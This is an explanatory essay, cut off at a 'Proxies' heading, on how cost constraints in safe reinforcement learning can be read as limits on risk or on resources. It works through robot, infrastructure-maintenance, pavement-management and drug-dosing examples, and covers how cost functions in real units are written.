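# Reading cost constraints in safe reinforcement learning as limits on risk or on resources

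## What a cost constraint says and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, gets a score after each action, and over many attempts learns behaviour that earns a higher total. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where a high score is not enough. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning in problems where the system must also perform reasonably, or respect safety constraints, during training, in use, or both. A common way to express such a requirement is to keep a second total, the cost, and limit it. The cost may count collisions, seconds spent near people, units of battery charge or money. The constraint has the same mathematical form in every case, but the meaning of exceeding the limit depends on what the cost counts.

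### The model

At each step, a robot that delivers parcels is in some state, which includes where it is, how much charge it has and who is standing nearby. It picks an action, such as turning left or waiting, and receives a reward, a number that its designer has assigned to taking that action in that state. The rule it uses to pick actions is called a policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, so a policy may choose at random. An episode is one complete run of the task, here one trip. Traffic and luck vary, so the same policy produces different total rewards on different trips, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average total.

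A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function, which gives each step a second number separate from the reward, and a limit, d. The problem becomes:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each of the T steps of an episode, and E means the average over many episodes. The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those whose total cost per episode averages no more than d. A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) used this form for its experiments, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from it. Many papers also give later steps less weight.

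The limit applies to an average, so a single trip can exceed d by any amount if enough other trips stay under it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns that an expected budget does not guarantee safety on individual runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines many formulations, some of them stricter, but the expected-cost constraint is the usual starting point.

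The definition also requires little of a cost. Ray and colleagues define the total cost in the same way as the total reward, with c in place of r. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, goes further and describes a CMDP as an ordinary decision problem with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what the agent may do. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cost of a step is any number between zero and some maximum, and the limit is any non-negative number, with no unit specified for either. Multiplying every cost and the limit by 1,000 therefore leaves the same policies within the limit. This lets a designer convert kilojoules to joules without changing the problem, but it also means that a designer who enters seconds instead of joules cannot discover the mistake from the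 mathematics.

The theory also does not specify the limit d. Ray and colleagues describe it as a setting that a human selects. They published test environments with their paper that provide costs but no limit, because they consider choosing one to be the designer's job.

### From telephone networks to robots

The CMDP was originally a tool for handling several objectives, not for safety. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the book that most later papers cite for it, Altman (1999) considers a single controller that minimises one cost while inequality constraints limit the others. The objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, come from telecommunications, and Altman's handbook chapter *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* shows why the problem arose there. Older networks each carried one kind of traffic, but newer ones carried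 voice, video and data together, each with its own bandwidth needs and bounds on delay and loss. Limiting an average is fairly natural in that setting, since a phone call can tolerate a few late packets.

As late as 2015, constraints had no special status in safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández sorted the ways of changing an agent's objective into four groups: adding constraints, planning for the worst case, trading average return against a measure of risk such as variance, and a remaining group of methods borrowed mostly from finance.

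Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without doing damage. They argued partly from ordinary engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it out of the circumstances that lead to harm. They also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases and moving objects. By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The proposal seems to have caught on, since Kushwaha and colleagues now call the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the prevalent formalism of the field.

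### Why not just charge a fine?

The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward and train as usual. When OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* in 2019, it explained its objection to this approach with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

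Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also object that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, even if the agent behaves well by the end.

That second objection is weaker than it looks, because a constraint does not solve the problem either. Ray and colleagues concede that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to keep to the limit during exploration. If the fine is adjusted until the car complies, there is a period before that when the car does not comply. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) reports that, with the standard adjusting method, policies do not consistently satisfy the constraints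 during training.

The first objection has held up better. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, extend it to deep learning. They argue that a penalty coefficient means nothing on its own because it only weighs one quantity against others that may have different units, whereas a limit has the same units as the thing it limits. In their example, a neural network must have at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding a satisfactory coefficient by repeatedly halving the search range took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. They also argue that raising a published limit is a visible change that people can contest, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They think penalties may suit soft preferences better. For non-negotiable requirements,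 their case for constraints seems right, because a stated limit can be checked.

 

Anyone can compare what the system does with a stated limit, but not with a coefficient. This advantage depends on someone having written down what the limit counts.

Ray and colleagues also point out that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit marks that point, while a penalty keeps rewarding reductions below it. This fits battery use better than collisions, since charge left at the end of a trip may be worth nothing, but it is hard to name a number of collisions so low that fewer would be no better.

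A more basic criticism is that constraints don't remove the difficulty of specifying safe behavior, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a bad one gives an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues answer that an agent can learn costs from human feedback, just as it can learn rewards, and that a rule against striking humans, unlike a reward for assembling widgets, carries over from one job to the next. Both replies are reasonable, but the constraint is still only as good as its cost function.

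### Two routes

In a simple application of the formula, the delivery robot has two ways to reach its customer, and the limit on expected cost is 25 per trip.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 10 |

Always taking A breaks the limit, while always taking B earns 60 but leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused. If the robot instead takes A with probability p, its expected cost is 40p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 30p, which stays within 25 as long as p is at most one half. Its expected reward is 60 + 40p, which rises with p. So the best policy is to choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which gives an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected reward of 80.

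In CMDPs generally, the best policy may need to randomise, a result that *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits to Altman's book. Without constraints, some policy that never randomises is always among the best. Kushwaha and colleagues associate the need to randomise with multiple constraints, but the robot has only one and still needs to randomise. It does not need to do so much, since *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomising.

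The example also exposes a problem with fixed penalties. If the robot loses p points of reward for each unit of cost, A is worth 100 − 40p and B is worth 60 − 10p. The robot therefore always takes A when p is below 4/3 and always takes B when p is above it. At p = 4/3, the Lagrange multiplier, every mixture of A and B is worth the same, including the one that always takes A and breaks the limit, so no fixed penalty makes the fair coin the only best choice.

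Letting the algorithm adjust the penalty weight is therefore less simple than the car example suggests. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a simulation with one state and two actions. When the weight adjusted quickly and the policy slowly, the policy settled on the right mixture of actions. When the policy adjusted faster, it kept swinging between the two extremes. According to the post, nearly all the papers using this two-speed method had updated the policy faster. Ramirez and colleagues had a related difficulty in a small problem of their own, where the adaptive method found the right answer provided that a sufficiently damped controller updated the weight.

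Some users will not accept a random policy. According to the blog post, accountability and explanation become awkward when chance determines what a customer sees or how a car drives. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) names medical decisions as a field where people often prefer a policy without randomness even though it earns less. The robot would earn 20 points less per trip under such a policy. An operator could get the same average as the random policy by sending the robot along A on odd-numbered trips and B on even ones, but then the trip number has to be part of the state.

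### The same 25, twice

That calculation did not depend on what the cost means. In their survey, Kushwaha and colleagues write that each cost function usually represents some unsafe behaviour or some use of resources, and they give one formula for both. Liu and colleagues, in another survey, introduce constraints as a way "to ensure safety or limit resource consumption", with examples that include a robot on limited energy, a family sharing a phone data plan and a car that must not cause an accident. They separate limits on a running total, where they put energy, from limits on every step, where they put accidents. But Safety Gym adds up unsafe contacts over an episode, just as one would add up energy, so the form of a constraint doesn't reliably show what it limits.

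Suppose first that the robot's cost is seconds spent close to pedestrians. This is a risk reading, because the cost stands in for the chance or severity of harm. Over 1,000 trips in a year, the coin-tossing policy spends about 25,000 seconds near people, or just under seven hours, and chance will rarely move that total by more than about 4%. Individual trips often exceed the limit, with 40 seconds spent near people. That may be acceptable if the operator cares about total exposure over the year, because trips with less exposure offset those with more.

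Now suppose that the cost is battery charge and the battery holds 25 units. This is a resource reading, where the cost measures an amount used up. Route A needs 40 units, so the robot stops partway on every trip along it. The 15 units left over from a trip along B can't make up the shortfall, since the battery never holds more than 25. The policy satisfies the expected-cost constraint as written, but half the trips fail. If the robot earns points only when the parcel arrives, its average reward falls from 80 to 30 a trip, which is half of what it would earn by always taking route B.

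## Deciding whether the limit is on a risk or on a resource

The right reading is obvious for the delivery robot's battery, but less so for a lifetime cap on a toxic drug, or for a city's limit on the losses it expects from ageing bridges, which the city may well state in money. Asking a few questions about the quantity is usually enough to decide between the two readings.

### Questions about the quantity

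One way to tell whether a limit is on a resource or a risk is to check whether the agent knows the amount when it acts. Resource use tends to be known in advance, while harm from a risk tends to depend on chance. For example, a road agency that orders a repair at a fixed price knows what it will pay, but if it leaves a bridge alone, it can't know whether the bridge will fail that year. The difference matters because an agent that knows the amount can refuse any action that would take it past the limit.

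Agents rarely know exactly how much of a resource an action will use. A Mars rover, for example, can only estimate the energy a drive will take, because its maps leave the slope of the ground uncertain. In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) treat limits on fuel, energy and communication under such uncertainty with the same risk-averse measures that they apply to the objective. One of these is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost across a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Fuel is still a resource in this case, because burning it uses it up, but the limit has to allow for the agent using more than expected.

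The effect of a single overrun matters more for deciding how strictly to enforce a limit than for deciding what the limit measures. One delivery with a long spell near people may do no harm, whereas one that needs more charge than the battery holds fails immediately. But not every limit that must hold every time is on a resource. Kushwaha and colleagues list many that are not, including torque in a robot arm, pressure in a chemical plant and the size of one dose of a drug. Exceeding any of these once can wreck equipment or injure someone, yet none of them is a supply that runs down. Some resource limits can also be exceeded without failure. For example, a household that goes over its phone data plan may just pay a surcharge.

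One way to tell a resource from a risk is to ask whether the quantity can be refilled. Charging restores a battery, and a public budget resets on a fixed date regardless of what the agent did before. Crew time also renews, but it can't be stored. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) simulates six machine bearings that share one maintenance crew, which can service one bearing per time step. Unused crew time is lost, so the limit applies separately at each step and no running total is needed. Harm has no such reset, so a manager who says the fleet has two injuries left this quarter is misreading a risk as a resource.

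One test is whether the amounts can be meaningfully added across steps. Litres and dollars can be, but torque can't, and a limit on its sum over an episode would permit one ruinous peak as long as the arm moved gently the rest of the time. Adding probabilities can give an expected number of failures rather than the chance of at least one. If a machine has a 1% chance of failing in each of 50 years and is restarted after every failure, the expected number of failures is 0.5, but the chance of at least one is about 39.5%. For the expected total to equal that chance, the cost has to count only the first failure. Kushwaha and colleagues use an indicator cost, which is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. This counts only the first failure if the episode ends there.

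A limit on a total also lets the agent save unused allowance for later in the episode. Saving is right for battery charge. If the limit is on time near pedestrians, though, a robot that keeps its distance all morning can crowd people in the afternoon, and the operator should decide before training starts whether that is acceptable.

If the answers still conflict, what happens when the total reaches the limit can help settle the question. The limit is probably on a resource if reaching it stops the system, as when a robot uses up its 25 units of charge, or leaves somebody with a bill. A robot that reaches a limit of 25 seconds near pedestrians keeps running, but harm has become a little more likely than the operator wanted, which suggests that the limit is on a risk.

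### What "exposure" means

Designers often label a cost "exposure", which is unhelpful, because the word means different things in vehicle safety, toxicology and finance.

ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates exposure by how often or how long a vehicle is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous, such as driving on a wet road. It combines that rating with ratings for how severe the injury could be and how well people could control the situation. The number of seconds the robot spends near pedestrians measures exposure in this sense, but not how likely contact is in each second or how bad it would be. The robot could lower this cost by driving past people twice as fast, which might well increase the danger.

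In toxicology, exposure is contact with a substance, and many kinds of long-term harm depend on the accumulated dose. A worker who breathes a low concentration all year may take in more than one who breathes a high concentration for an hour. Doses add up, as amounts of a resource do, although the body may clear part of one dose before the next arrives.

A bank uses "exposure" to mean the amount at stake. If it lends $1 million, its exposure is $1 million whether the borrower is a sound power company or a failing restaurant. To get the expected loss, the bank multiplies that amount by the chance of default and by the share it would not recover. With a 1% chance of default and a 60% share, the expected loss is $6,000. The bank can add up its exposures to different borrowers on a given day, but not its exposure on a single loan over time. If a cost function charged the agent $1 million at every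 monthly step, the total would reach $12 million after a year, although the bank never had more than $1 million to lose on the loan.

### Quantities that accumulate and also do harm

For most quantities, the answers point the same way. The last two rows of this table are the awkward ones.

| Quantity | Does the agent know the amount? | What does one overrun do? | Does it refill? | Does it add up? | Reading |
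|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Nearly | The robot stops | Yes, at the dock | Yes | Resource |
| Repair budget | Yes, if prices are fixed | Depends on the funder | Yes, on a set date | Yes | Resource |
| Motor torque | Yes | May break the arm | Nothing to refill | No | Risk |
| Seconds near pedestrians | Not exactly | Usually nothing | No | Yes | Risk |
| Battery wear | Roughly | Usually nothing | Only with a new pack | Yes | Depends on use |
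| Lifetime dose of a toxic drug | Yes | Raises the chance of harm | No | Yes | Risk, counted like a resource |

Charging a battery overnight restores its charge, but each cycle permanently removes a little capacity, and the losses build up until someone replaces the pack. For a warehouse fleet, this wear is mostly an expense, so the operator can average it over all the robots. For a drone that flies over crowds, the same wear raises the chance that the pack fails in the air, and limiting the fleet's average wear doesn't protect the people under the drone with the most worn battery.

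Doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, can damage the heart, and the danger grows with the total amount a patient has ever received. Doctors therefore track each patient's lifetime dose and keep it under a cap. They count it as they would a resource, since each dose is a known amount, doses add up and nothing restores the allowance. But the cap is a limit on risk, because its purpose is to protect the heart and it applies even when the hospital has plenty of the drug.

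This combination rules out the usual limit on an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of heart damage is 1% at a lifetime total of 300 units, 4% at 400 and 20% at 500. If every patient receives 400 units, the drug harms 4% of them. If half receive 300 and half receive 500, the average is still 400, so the policy satisfies an expected-cost constraint with that limit, but the drug harms 10.5% of patients. The cap therefore has to hold for each patient, as it would for a battery, but its value has to be based on how the risk of harm rises with the total dose. This lifetime cap is needed in addition to the single-dose limit that Kushwaha and colleagues mention, because a patient can stay under the single-dose limit at every visit and still exceed the lifetime cap.

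### One simulated system under both kinds of limit

Bridges and pipes wear out in a similar way, and the agencies that maintain them often have both a spending cap and a safety target. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, tried each kind of limit on the same simulated system. Its ten components form four links in a network between two points, and the system fails when no working route connects those points. Over 50 years, each component deteriorates from intact towards severe damage. It can fail from any state, but failure is more likely when the damage is worse.

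Each year, ten agents, one per component, decide whether to inspect their component and whether to leave it alone, partly repair it or replace it. An inspection costs 1.5% as much as a replacement and identifies the true damage state 70% to 84% of the time. The agents share information and minimise one total cost, which includes inspection, maintenance, planned shutdowns and the expected losses from damage.

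The two limits look like this:

Budget: Σ γᵗmₜ ≤ b, over each five-year period, in every run

Risk: E[Σ γᵗℓₜ] ≤ d, over all 50 years, on average

Here mₜ is spending on inspection and maintenance in year t, and ℓₜ is the loss from damage. The discount factor γ is 0.975, so each year counts 2.5% less than the one before. One set of experiments used nine budgets, from 5% to 30% of the cost of rebuilding the system, and another used nine risk limits, from 1 to 3.25 times that cost. Both limits are sums of money, so a reader can't tell from the unit which one limits a resource and which one limits a risk.

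The size of the losses shows that the limit is on a risk. A system failure incurs an immediate loss of 50 times the rebuild cost, plus 2.5 times that cost for each year the system stays down. Even after discounting, a single failure puts a run far above the loosest risk limit, and since intact components sometimes fail too, no policy could keep every run below it. The limit therefore makes sense only as an average over runs. If the one-off loss from system failure were the only loss, a limit of 2.75 without discounting would allow about one failure in every 18 lifetimes of the system.

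#### Why each limit needed its own method

Every action in the simulation has a fixed price, so the total spent is always known. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou added this total to the state, and if the agents choose work that would exceed the cap, the simulation carries out none of it. The mathematician Richard Bellman considered this approach in 1956 but said that, with the computer memory then available, it "founders on the reef of dimensionality". Andriotis and Papakonstantinou think this obstacle has largely gone.

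The same device is impractical for risk because the total loss depends on chance, and the agents would have to carry a whole probability distribution in the state instead of a single number. The paper instead penalised losses with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier. The same formula can also limit the probability of failure. The loss is then 1 in the year the system first fails and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and d becomes a probability.

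The paper calls the budget a hard constraint and the risk limit a soft one, but these labels don't mean the same thing as "resource" and "risk". It points out that a budget can also limit average spending if the problem calls for it, and that a limit on the probability of exceeding some total becomes a hard cap when the permitted probability is 0. (The paper gives 1, apparently by mistake.) It also assumes fixed prices, while acknowledging that some repairs may cost more when the damage is worse. An agency with unpredictable repair bills would have a resource limit that it could not enforce as exactly.

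#### What the limits did

Without any limit, the best of the conventional maintenance rules tuned for comparison cost about 42% more over the system's life than the trained agents' policy.

When the budget tightened, the agents cut inspections first, giving up information to keep money for an emergency. They reserved inspections mainly for component 4, the most vulnerable part of the shortest route through the network. Replacing one component takes 10% of the rebuild cost, so a five-year cap of 15% pays for one replacement and little else. At the paper's prices, inspecting all ten components once would use a tenth of that budget. Caps of 5% and 7.5% ruled out any replacement.

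Cutting the budget cap from 20% to 15% raised risk out of proportion to the money it saved, while caps of about 25% or more made practically no difference. Over 50 years, total maintenance spending changed less than its distribution among years and components did. The probability of system failure tended to peak just before a new budget period began. In one run under the 20% cap, component 7 failed in year 38 and stayed broken until year 40, when new money became available. Because the budget renews on dates unrelated to when components fail, the people who depend on the system bear the risk until the next renewal.

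Tighter risk limits instead raised spending on maintenance, and the agents learned to replace components on the same link together so that repairs closed it less often. Inspection spending barely changed, since frequently repaired components spend less time in bad condition and there is less to find out. When the limit was below twice the rebuild cost, the agents could meet it only by replacing components so often that the authors consider the policies practically unrealistic. When it was above about 2.75 times that cost, the total cost was practically the same as with no limit.

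The agents without a limit were already weighing expected losses against the cost of preventing them. A risk limit below the level they chose makes an agent spend more on extra prevention than the monetary value assigned to the losses it avoids. That is sensible only if this value understates the harm, as it may when the losses include deaths. A tight budget needs no such justification, because an agency may not have the money.

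The thresholds of 25% and 2.75 apply only to this system, with its assumed losses and with deterioration rates taken as known, so a real agency would have to find its own.

#### Later work

The 2020 study was early, and two papers from July 2025 also address budget limits. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) deals with annual caps and notes that handling budgets explicitly in deep reinforcement learning for infrastructure networks had still received little attention. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (2025) explains that such budgets are difficult partly because money spent on one asset is no longer available for another, so the planner has to consider combinations of actions across the whole network.

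Lee and colleagues' study of six bearings comes closer to contrasting the two readings. Servicing a bearing costs 25, and a failure costs between 100 and 10,000, depending on the experiment. They compared reinforcement learning agents that minimise expected cost with a planner that searches 20 steps ahead and gives any failure an infinite cost. The planner produced schedules without failures, and its total cost hardly changed as the penalty for failure rose. The learning agents saved money when failures were cheap, but still let some bearings fail when the penalty was high. Multiplying the penalty during training had a negligible effect. Forbidding inaction when a bearing had less than a quarter of its life left reduced failures more, but at considerable extra cost, and the agents still did not match the planner.

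So a risk can be treated as strictly as Andriotis and Papakonstantinou treated money, at least when there is enough warning. The planner works from an estimate of each bearing's remaining life, whereas a component in the earlier system could fail while intact. Lee and colleagues left constrained Markov decision processes for future work, so their result is evidence against relying on penalties, but provides little evidence about how a learning agent with a proper cost limit would have done.

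### Arizona's roads, where money was the objective

An agency also has to decide which quantity to limit. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou limited spending in one set of experiments and let risk vary. Arizona's transportation department had done roughly the opposite with a system it first used in 1980 to plan highway repairs.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983) describes how the model worked. Engineers divided 7,400 miles of highway into one-mile segments and assigned each to one of 120 condition states, based mainly on roughness and cracking. For each of 17 treatments, from routine maintenance to recycling the surface, they estimated the probability that a segment would be in each state a year later. The model then searched for the cheapest set of treatments that would keep the network up to standard for five years.

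The standards were set as shares of the road network's mileage. On roads with more than 10,000 vehicles a day, at least 80% of the mileage had to have acceptable roughness, and no more than 5% could be unacceptably rough. On roads with 2,000 vehicles a day or fewer, at least 50% had to be acceptable and no more than 25% could be unacceptable. Cracking had separate standards. The department took the standards from the condition of its roads in 1980 because it judged the network to be in generally good condition.

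*A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) reports that the system saved $14 million in its first year, almost a third of the state's budget for preserving roads, and forecasts another $101 million in savings over the next four years. These are the developers' own figures, but they are for a system in use, whereas the results above are from simulations.

A standard for road condition is closer to a risk limit than to a resource limit, because the condition of a segment next year depends partly on chance. But the average predicts the actual outcome much more closely than the average loss does in the ten-component system, because the standard covers thousands of segments. In the Federal Highway Administration's example, each of 1,000 miles has an 80% chance of ending the year in the best state, so the expected total is 800 miles. If the segments deteriorate independently,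 the actual total will rarely differ from 800 by more than about 25 miles. A harsh winter that damages every road at once would violate the independence assumption, and the average would then be a poorer guide to any one year.

Managers still had to stay within a budget, but they checked it outside the model. If the cheapest acceptable programme cost more than the department had, they would choose new standards and run the model again. *Fuzzy Set-Based and Performance-Oriented Pavement Network Optimization System* (1997) later made a uniform annual budget the constraint and road condition the objective. It also calculated the smallest budget that would meet a given standard, and found that this amount rose sharply once the required share of smooth road passed 91%.

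*Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System* (Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni) describes a related model that Alaska's transportation department could use to find either the best road conditions for a fixed budget or the lowest cost for fixed standards. Alaska's managers picked target conditions, which committed the department to a specific level of spending. Arizona eventually replaced its original models with commercial software, partly so that it could also plan routine maintenance. *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System* (Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet, 2006) reports one run of that software with limits on road performance and one with limits on the budget.

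Even if both versions can lead to the same repairs, which quantity has the limit matters when the forecast turns out wrong. If the price of asphalt jumps, an agency that holds to its standards spends more, and one that holds to its budget lets the roads get worse.

Later descriptions sometimes confuse a limit on road condition with a limit on spending. *20/30 Hindsight* (1996), a retrospective on Arizona's system, describes it as minimising the cost of keeping roads at specified standards. *Repair Lot Skyline* (2026) cites the same system as a leading example of choosing repairs under a budget constraint. Someone who read only the second description would think that Arizona had fixed its spending and accepted whatever road conditions resulted, when it had fixed the condition of its roads and minimised the cost of achieving it.

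## Writing the cost function in real units

A designer who knows whether a limit is on a risk or a resource still has to write the cost function, which determines what the total measures. A limit of 25 on the delivery robot might allow 25 steps near people, 25 collisions or 25 kilojoules, depending on the cost function behind it. These are the usual options:

| Cost of a step | What the average total measures | Example of a limit |
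|---|---|---|
| 1 on every step in a hazard | Time in the hazard | 25 steps in 1,000, or 2.5% of the time |
| 1 once, on a failure that ends the episode | Probability of failure | 0.01, or one trip in 100 |
| The size of each loss when it happens | Expected loss | $5 a trip |
| A meter reading | Consumption | 900 kilojoules a trip |
| Speed, distance or a danger score | Nothing in real units until someone calibrates it | None yet |

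### Time in a hazard

If the cost is 1 on each step the robot spends near a pedestrian and 0 on every other step, the total cost is the number of steps spent near pedestrians. If every trip lasts 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 on the average total cost per trip lets the robot spend an average of up to 2.5% of its time near pedestrians.

A limit counted in steps depends on how often the robot acts. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 25 steps in 2.5 seconds. If an engineer later makes it act twenty times a second, the same driving has a cost of 50 and exceeds the limit, although nothing has changed for the pedestrians. Setting the cost to the length of the step in seconds and the limit to 2.5 seconds fixes this.

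The designer also has to choose whether to limit the total number of steps near people or their share of the trip. On a trip of 200 steps, 25 steps near people are 12.5% of the time. A robot can reduce the share by waiting in an empty courtyard after driving through a crowd, and it can reduce the total by ending the episode early. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compared training methods on a simulated hopping robot whose episodes can end early. Early in training, one method had lower average totals than another, but its episodes were also much shorter, which can make a total deceptively low.

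### Frequencies instead of penalty weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, made an early case for using indicator costs to specify behaviour. They wanted to control characters in video games, and they showed how the total cost turns into a frequency:

E[Σ γᵗcₜ] = Z × Pr(behaviour), where Z = Σ γᵗ

Each step costs 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost of a step is the probability of the behaviour on that step. The expected total cost is the average of these probabilities multiplied by Z. Without discounting, Z is the number of steps. Discounting makes Z smaller and gives early steps more weight in the average. Dividing the limit by Z gives a rate between 0 and 1, so an undiscounted limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 0.025.

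This lets a designer take the limit straight from the requirement. With an arbitrary cost function, a reasonable limit can be hard to guess. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the researchers had to train an agent without constraints to find out what costs were typical before they could choose their limits.

In one test, an agent had to cross an arena to a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain (lava) 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. The corresponding limits on indicator costs are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01.

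They first tried to get this behaviour with fixed penalties. They chose seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that complied and performed well, and with all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

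A finer search might have found a combination that worked, but with seven sizes per penalty, every new requirement multiplies the number of training runs by seven. Constrained training avoids this search by adjusting the weights as it goes. Each requirement was easy to state as a frequency, and constrained training handled each one well on its own. When Roy and colleagues imposed five at once, adding limits on speed and on time off the ground, the agent obeyed all five but never learned to reach the goal. They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes and letting the weight on that constraint also raise the weight on the main reward.

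The limits also permit behavior that a reader of the requirements might not expect. The 99% for lava is an average over steps, so an agent could spend one episode in every hundred entirely in lava. The energy cost is 1 when the agent's energy is below a minimum, so it limits the time spent nearly empty. The agent may use any amount of energy as long as it recharges soon enough. That is fine for a game character, but an operator who pays for electricity would need to measure how much the agent uses.

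In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) describes the designer's job as writing a detector for each behaviour and choosing a target rate. Roy concedes that some behaviours are hard to capture with a yes-or-no detector and that training takes longer, but argues that designers save more time by not repeatedly redesigning the reward.

### Probability of failure

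For some failures, duration doesn't matter. A robot that falls down a flight of stairs has failed, however many time steps it spends at the bottom. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first appeared in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki assign a cost of 1 to such a failure only once, as the agent leaves the error state and the episode ends. They prove that the average total cost, without discounting, is then the probability of failure.

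Geibel and Wysotzki's main example is a tank that feeds a distillation column in a chemical plant. The inflows are random, and the controller chooses the outflow. The liquid level and the concentrations of two substances must, with at least a chosen probability, stay within set ranges for the whole run. The simulation stops at the first breach and records a cost of 1. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that later breaches don't matter for this requirement, because the run has already failed. A plant manager who cared how long the tank stayed out of range would need to let the simulation continue and record a cost for every step out of range.

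Stopping the episode after a breach can make an early failure earn more reward than a careful run. The tank controller loses reward whenever the outflow differs from its ideal value, and the best reward it can get on any step is zero. After a breach, it gets zero for the rest of the run. Only the limit on risk discourages it from failing early.

The choice of cost function can turn a limit on a resource into a limit on risk. Geibel and Wysotzki cite work by Dolgov and Durfee (2004) that limits the probability of exceeding a resource limit. If the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 when its battery runs flat and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the share of trips that leave it stranded, but not how much charge the other trips use. With a limit of 0.01, the robot could no longer choose between its two routes with equal probability, since that leaves it stranded half the time.

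### Losses and amounts

A count of failures gives a scuffed wall and a broken leg the same weight. The designer can distinguish them by setting each event's cost to the loss it causes, which makes the average total cost the expected loss. Suppose a scuff costs $20 and happens on one trip in 100, while a broken leg costs $50,000 and happens on one trip in a million. The expected loss is 20 cents a trip from scuffs and 5 cents from broken legs, or 25 cents in all.

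With a limit of 25 cents, a robot that learned to stop scuffing walls could injure people five times as often and still comply. Some designers will accept this exchange because repairs and compensation are paid from the same account, but others will object to it. Geibel and Wysotzki, for example, think it inappropriate for a chemical plant's return, which represents its yield, to include the cost of an explosion that affects human lives. Designers who object can prevent the exchange by setting a separate limit on injuries.

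Driving research often measures severity in physical terms. *BAP-SRL* (2026), on planning a vehicle's movements at intersections, multiplies the probability of a collision by its harm, measured as the sudden change in the vehicle's speed. The product is an expected change in speed. The probability rises as the time left before a collision shrinks.

Adding such products over many steps gives an expected loss only if each probability refers to a collision on that step. If it refers to a collision at any later time, the sum counts the same possible crash repeatedly. For example, if a car closes in on a lorry for 20 steps, with a 10% chance of an eventual crash at each step, the sum equals the loss from two certain crashes.

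Metered amounts are simpler. The cost of each step is the energy the robot draws, the litres it burns or the money it spends, and the total is the amount used. The designer still has to decide where to measure, since a reading taken at the motors leaves out the robot's computer and heater. If energy that flows back into the battery counts as a negative cost, the total is net consumption, which is suitable for limiting an electricity bill. But a limit on net consumption doesn't prevent the battery from running flat during a trip, because recharging later can bring the total back down.

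### Proxies

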